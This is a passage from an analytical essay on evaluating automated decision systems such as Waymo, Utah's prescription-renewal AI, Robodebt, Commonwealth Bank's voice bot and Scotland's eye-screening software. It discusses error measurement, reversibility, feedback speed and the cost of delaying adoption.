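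Agreement with human reviewers can't show that a system is better than the people it replaces. If Utah's system escalates a dangerous renewal that the reviewing doctor would have approved, the state's figures count this as overcaution. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes a partial remedy: reviewers rate the risk in each disagreement using an established academic scoring procedure. This separates trivial disagreements from dangerous ones but misses mistakes that the system and the doctor both make.

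Outcome measures also have gaps. Waymo's crash statistics don't count an ambulance stuck behind stalled cars, and a count of new crimes doesn't include people jailed unnecessarily. An outcome measure is a good basis for a decision only if it covers both wrong actions and failures to act.

### Who bears the errors

In all seven cases, people outside the organisation bear most of the harm from errors. Waymo comes closest to paying for its own mistakes, since it owns the cars and injured people can sue it. Doctronic originally used its terms of service to try to avoid paying for its mistakes.

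Whether people can contest an error depends largely on whether they can see it. People who received Robodebt notices knew they had not earned the income attributed to them, so their objections were good evidence, and DHS could have treated successful appeals as a warning. A woman whose cancer got a low score has no reason to contest the result until she has symptoms. A patient harmed by a renewed prescription may never suspect the renewal. Appeals can't reveal these errors, so the organisation has to follow up with people to find them.

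Visa applicants know that they waited or were refused, but not how the system classified them. Defendants in Dane County are better placed, because their lawyers saw the score and could dispute it before the judge decided. But no defendant can prove that they would have committed no crime if released.

### How far one fault can spread

The number of people a fault affects depends on how many people the system handles each day, how long staff take to notice the fault, and how long they then take to stop it. Waymo took about two months to notice its school-bus fault and update the cars, and faster detection would have helped a little. It would not have helped DHS, which took about five years to act on evidence it already had.

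A person in the process limits the damage from a system's errors only if they have evidence of their own. A Swedish radiologist sees the image as well as the score, and a judge hears the defence lawyer. Utah's reviewing doctors and the staff who handled Robodebt cases had no separate evidence to check the system's output against.

It also matters who can stop the system. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medicines, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. The state's medical board can only advise. So the decision to stop the pilot rests mainly with the state officials who approved it, which is a weak arrangement even if they are careful and honest.

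### Whether the organisation could go back

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July, with at most two months of data from the bot, the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

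Staff told their union that calls were rising. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer the phones. The union said the bank would not disclose its call volumes, and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts.

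Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. That statement doesn't mention calls, but the union says managers admitted failing to consider that an increase in calls would last for months. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites a newspaper report that the bank conceded calls had risen.

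Both sides' figures could be right. The bot may have reduced staff calls by 2,000 a week while demand grew for other reasons, in which case the bank still needed its staff even though the bot worked. The claimed saving also looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If each person works 35 hours a week, 45 people work 1,575 hours, so 2,000 fewer calls would make all 45 unnecessary only if each call took 47 minutes of staff time. The bot may also have shortened other calls, but the bank published no evidence of this.

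The bank could reverse its decision because the error came to light within weeks, while most of the staff were still available. It apologised and let them keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. But the reversal was incomplete. Rose's *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* reports that Kathryn Sullivan, who had spent her last years at the bank training its chatbot, told its annual meeting that some of the jobs offered back were different ones. The bank did not abandon AI either. It cut about 120 more jobs in 2026, though automation directly affected only six of them (Henderson (2026)).

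Scotland has made a lasting replacement in its eye-screening programme, which photographs the retinas of people with diabetes to find damage (retinopathy) before they lose their sight. Software has done the first grading since 2011, according to *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025). WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020), which dates the change to 2012, reports that the software clears about 40% of patients and people grade the rest. For the patients it clears, the process is AI-only, like the breast-screening design with the weakest evidence.

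The software checks whether the photographs are clear and looks for tiny dark spots, an early sign of damage. Macdonald and colleagues call it rules-based, but *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024) describes it as a support vector machine, an older form of machine learning.

Researchers tested the software twice before the launch. In the earlier study, they compared the software and the human graders with a reference standard, using 6,722 patients in one region. The software found 90.5% of patients with any retinopathy and the graders found 86.5%. For more serious disease, the graders found 99.1% and the software found 97.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

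The screening programme then asked for an audit in two other regions, which Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010) report in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*. Of 33,535 patients, the software cleared 127 whom human graders had marked for referral, an early recall or another examination. Seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed those cases and found the software wrong in 37 and right in 63. They reached no consensus on the other 27. Counting every disagreement as an error, as Utah's headline figure does, would have given more than three times as many errors as the ophthalmologists confirmed.

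The 37 errors amount to about one for every 330 patients the software cleared. Nearly all involved damage near the centre of the retina. Fleming and colleagues expected that few of those patients would have needed laser treatment and that the next screening would catch some of them. The audit did not check for patients the human graders had missed, so although it showed that the software was safe enough, it could not show which process was better.

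The audit also corrected the savings forecast. The earlier study had suggested that 45.7% of patients would need no human grading, but the figure in the audit was 36.3%, possibly because of dirt and faulty sensors in eight of the ten cameras. DHS and Commonwealth Bank could have done the same kind of check.

Scotland could still return to fully human grading because its graders handle about 60% of patients and would know how to do the rest of the work, though losing the software would raise their workload by about two thirds. The programme gives the software the same test as its human graders twice a year, using up to 100 images. A test of that size would reveal a breakdown but could easily miss a small decline in accuracy, since even a perfect result on 100 images is consistent with a 3% error rate.

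A system can also last because nobody bothers to replace it, so its age proves little by itself, but in this case there is also some economic evidence. *Costs and consequences of autograding* (2013) estimates that grading by hand instead would cost between £25,676 and £267,115 for each extra year of healthy life, and concludes that automated grading is likely to be considered cost-effective.

The seven cases differ in how far they could be reversed. Amsterdam could return to its old process at once because its caseworkers were still there. Waymo's passengers can switch to human drivers as long as other companies still employ drivers. DHS could stop averaging incomes and repay the money, but it could not undo the deaths or the years of distress.

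### What explains the differences

**Reversible and irreversible harm.** An invented system has a 70% chance of saving $1 million a year and a 30% chance of costing $2 million a year, and a year of use or testing would show which. Over ten years, the expected results are:

| Policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt now with no way back | $1.0 million |
| Test for a year, then adopt only if it works | $6.3 million |
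| Adopt now and go back after a year if it fails | $6.4 million |

Adopting at once is slightly better than testing first when going back to the old process is free, but testing first is better if going back costs more than about $330,000. Commonwealth Bank could have kept that cost close to zero by running its bot for six months before making any decisions about jobs. Where errors can kill people, as with blood thinners, going back doesn't undo the harm, so the evidence has to come from silent tests or from a process in which a person still decides.

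**Fast and slow feedback.** The bank's staff noticed the extra calls within weeks. The harm from a missed cancer can take two or three years to appear, and overdiagnosis takes longer still. A staged rollout with three-month steps and a two-year wait for outcomes would take eight steps before the first group's results were complete. When feedback is slow, an organisation needs either longer steps or an early measure that reliably predicts the outcome. In Utah, the AI's agreement with doctors could be such a measure, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts patients' health.

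**Frequent and rare events.** To have about an 80% chance of showing that a new process halves some harm, it must handle enough cases for the old process to have caused about 25 instances. This assumes that the old rate is known exactly. At Waymo's current 17 million miles a month, the time needed varies enormously:

| Harm | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 6.6 million | 12 days |
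| Crashes with serious injury or death | 119 million | 7 months |
| Fatal crashes only | 1.1 billion | 5½ years |

A city-wide power cut may happen once in several years, so waiting for 25 of them is impractical. Organisations have to create rare events through simulations, drills and invented test cases. For frequent errors, a few weeks of honest counting can be enough.

The cases differ in whether people can opt out of the AI system. Utah's patients can ask for a doctor, and women in the British breast screening trial can opt out. If many do, the organisation learns that something is wrong. Welfare recipients, defendants and visa applicants have no such choice, and pedestrians near a driverless taxi never agreed to its use. Systems imposed on people therefore need stronger evidence before launch, published results, and someone outside the organisation with the power to stop them.

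Good results among volunteers would not justify imposing a system on people who did not choose it. People who choose an app for their prescriptions may be healthier or better at describing their symptoms than people who would use it only because their clinic had closed its renewal desk. Some volunteers, such as Utah patients who have no doctor to go back to, have little choice.

### The cost of waiting

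Demanding evidence can do harm, because people keep getting the old process in the meantime. For example, the UK National Screening Committee (2021), which advises the government on screening, received a proposal in 2019 to automate the grading of eye screening in the rest of the UK, as Scotland had done, and declined it for lack of evidence. *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a new review found some systems as good as the first human grader and ready for testing in real services. By the time the committee stopped taking comments on that review in August 2026, Scotland had been using its software for about fifteen years.

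The committee had some reason for caution, since the newer systems vary by manufacturer and some may perform differently for people of different ages or ethnicities. But the review found no new British studies of whether the systems are good value for money, so one of the main questions was still open after seven years of waiting. A body that turns down a promising system for lack of evidence should also arrange for someone to collect that evidence.

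The main harm from the delay has probably been financial. The earlier Scottish study estimated a saving of £200,000 a year for 160,000 people with diabetes, or £1.25 each. At that rate, seven years of delay would cost nearly £9 million for every million people with diabetes. Human graders found serious disease about as often as the software did, so few patients are likely to have gone blind because of the wait.

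The objection is strongest for driverless taxis. At its current mileage, Waymo avoids about 640 injury crashes a year, and evidence for that benefit already exists. Establishing the cars' death rate with certainty will take years, and if they were held back until then, many people would be injured in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

The argument against waiting has moderate force in breast screening. If the Swedish result held in the UK, AI support would find about 3,000 more cancers a year, though some would be overdiagnosed and double reading would find others later. The British trial reduces the harm of waiting because two of its three arms use AI, so about 460,000 women will get AI-supported screening while researchers find out whether it helps.

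Utah's patients would lose little if the state kept doctor review for longer. They can already renew through the app, so the longer review would mainly take up doctors' time, and patients would wait somewhat longer if the doctors fell behind. Canada's visa system is already running, and publishing its error rates would delay nobody's application. Amsterdam's caution does have a downside for applicants, who are back with caseworkers whose bias the city has measured but not corrected. However, the pilot gave no good reason to expect that the model would treat them better. Dane County's defendants would have lost nothing by waiting, because the score did not improve outcomes.

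The objection fails completely for Robodebt. By the government's forecast, a month spent checking a sample of debts would have postponed about A$50 million in savings. Actual savings were about A$4 million a month.
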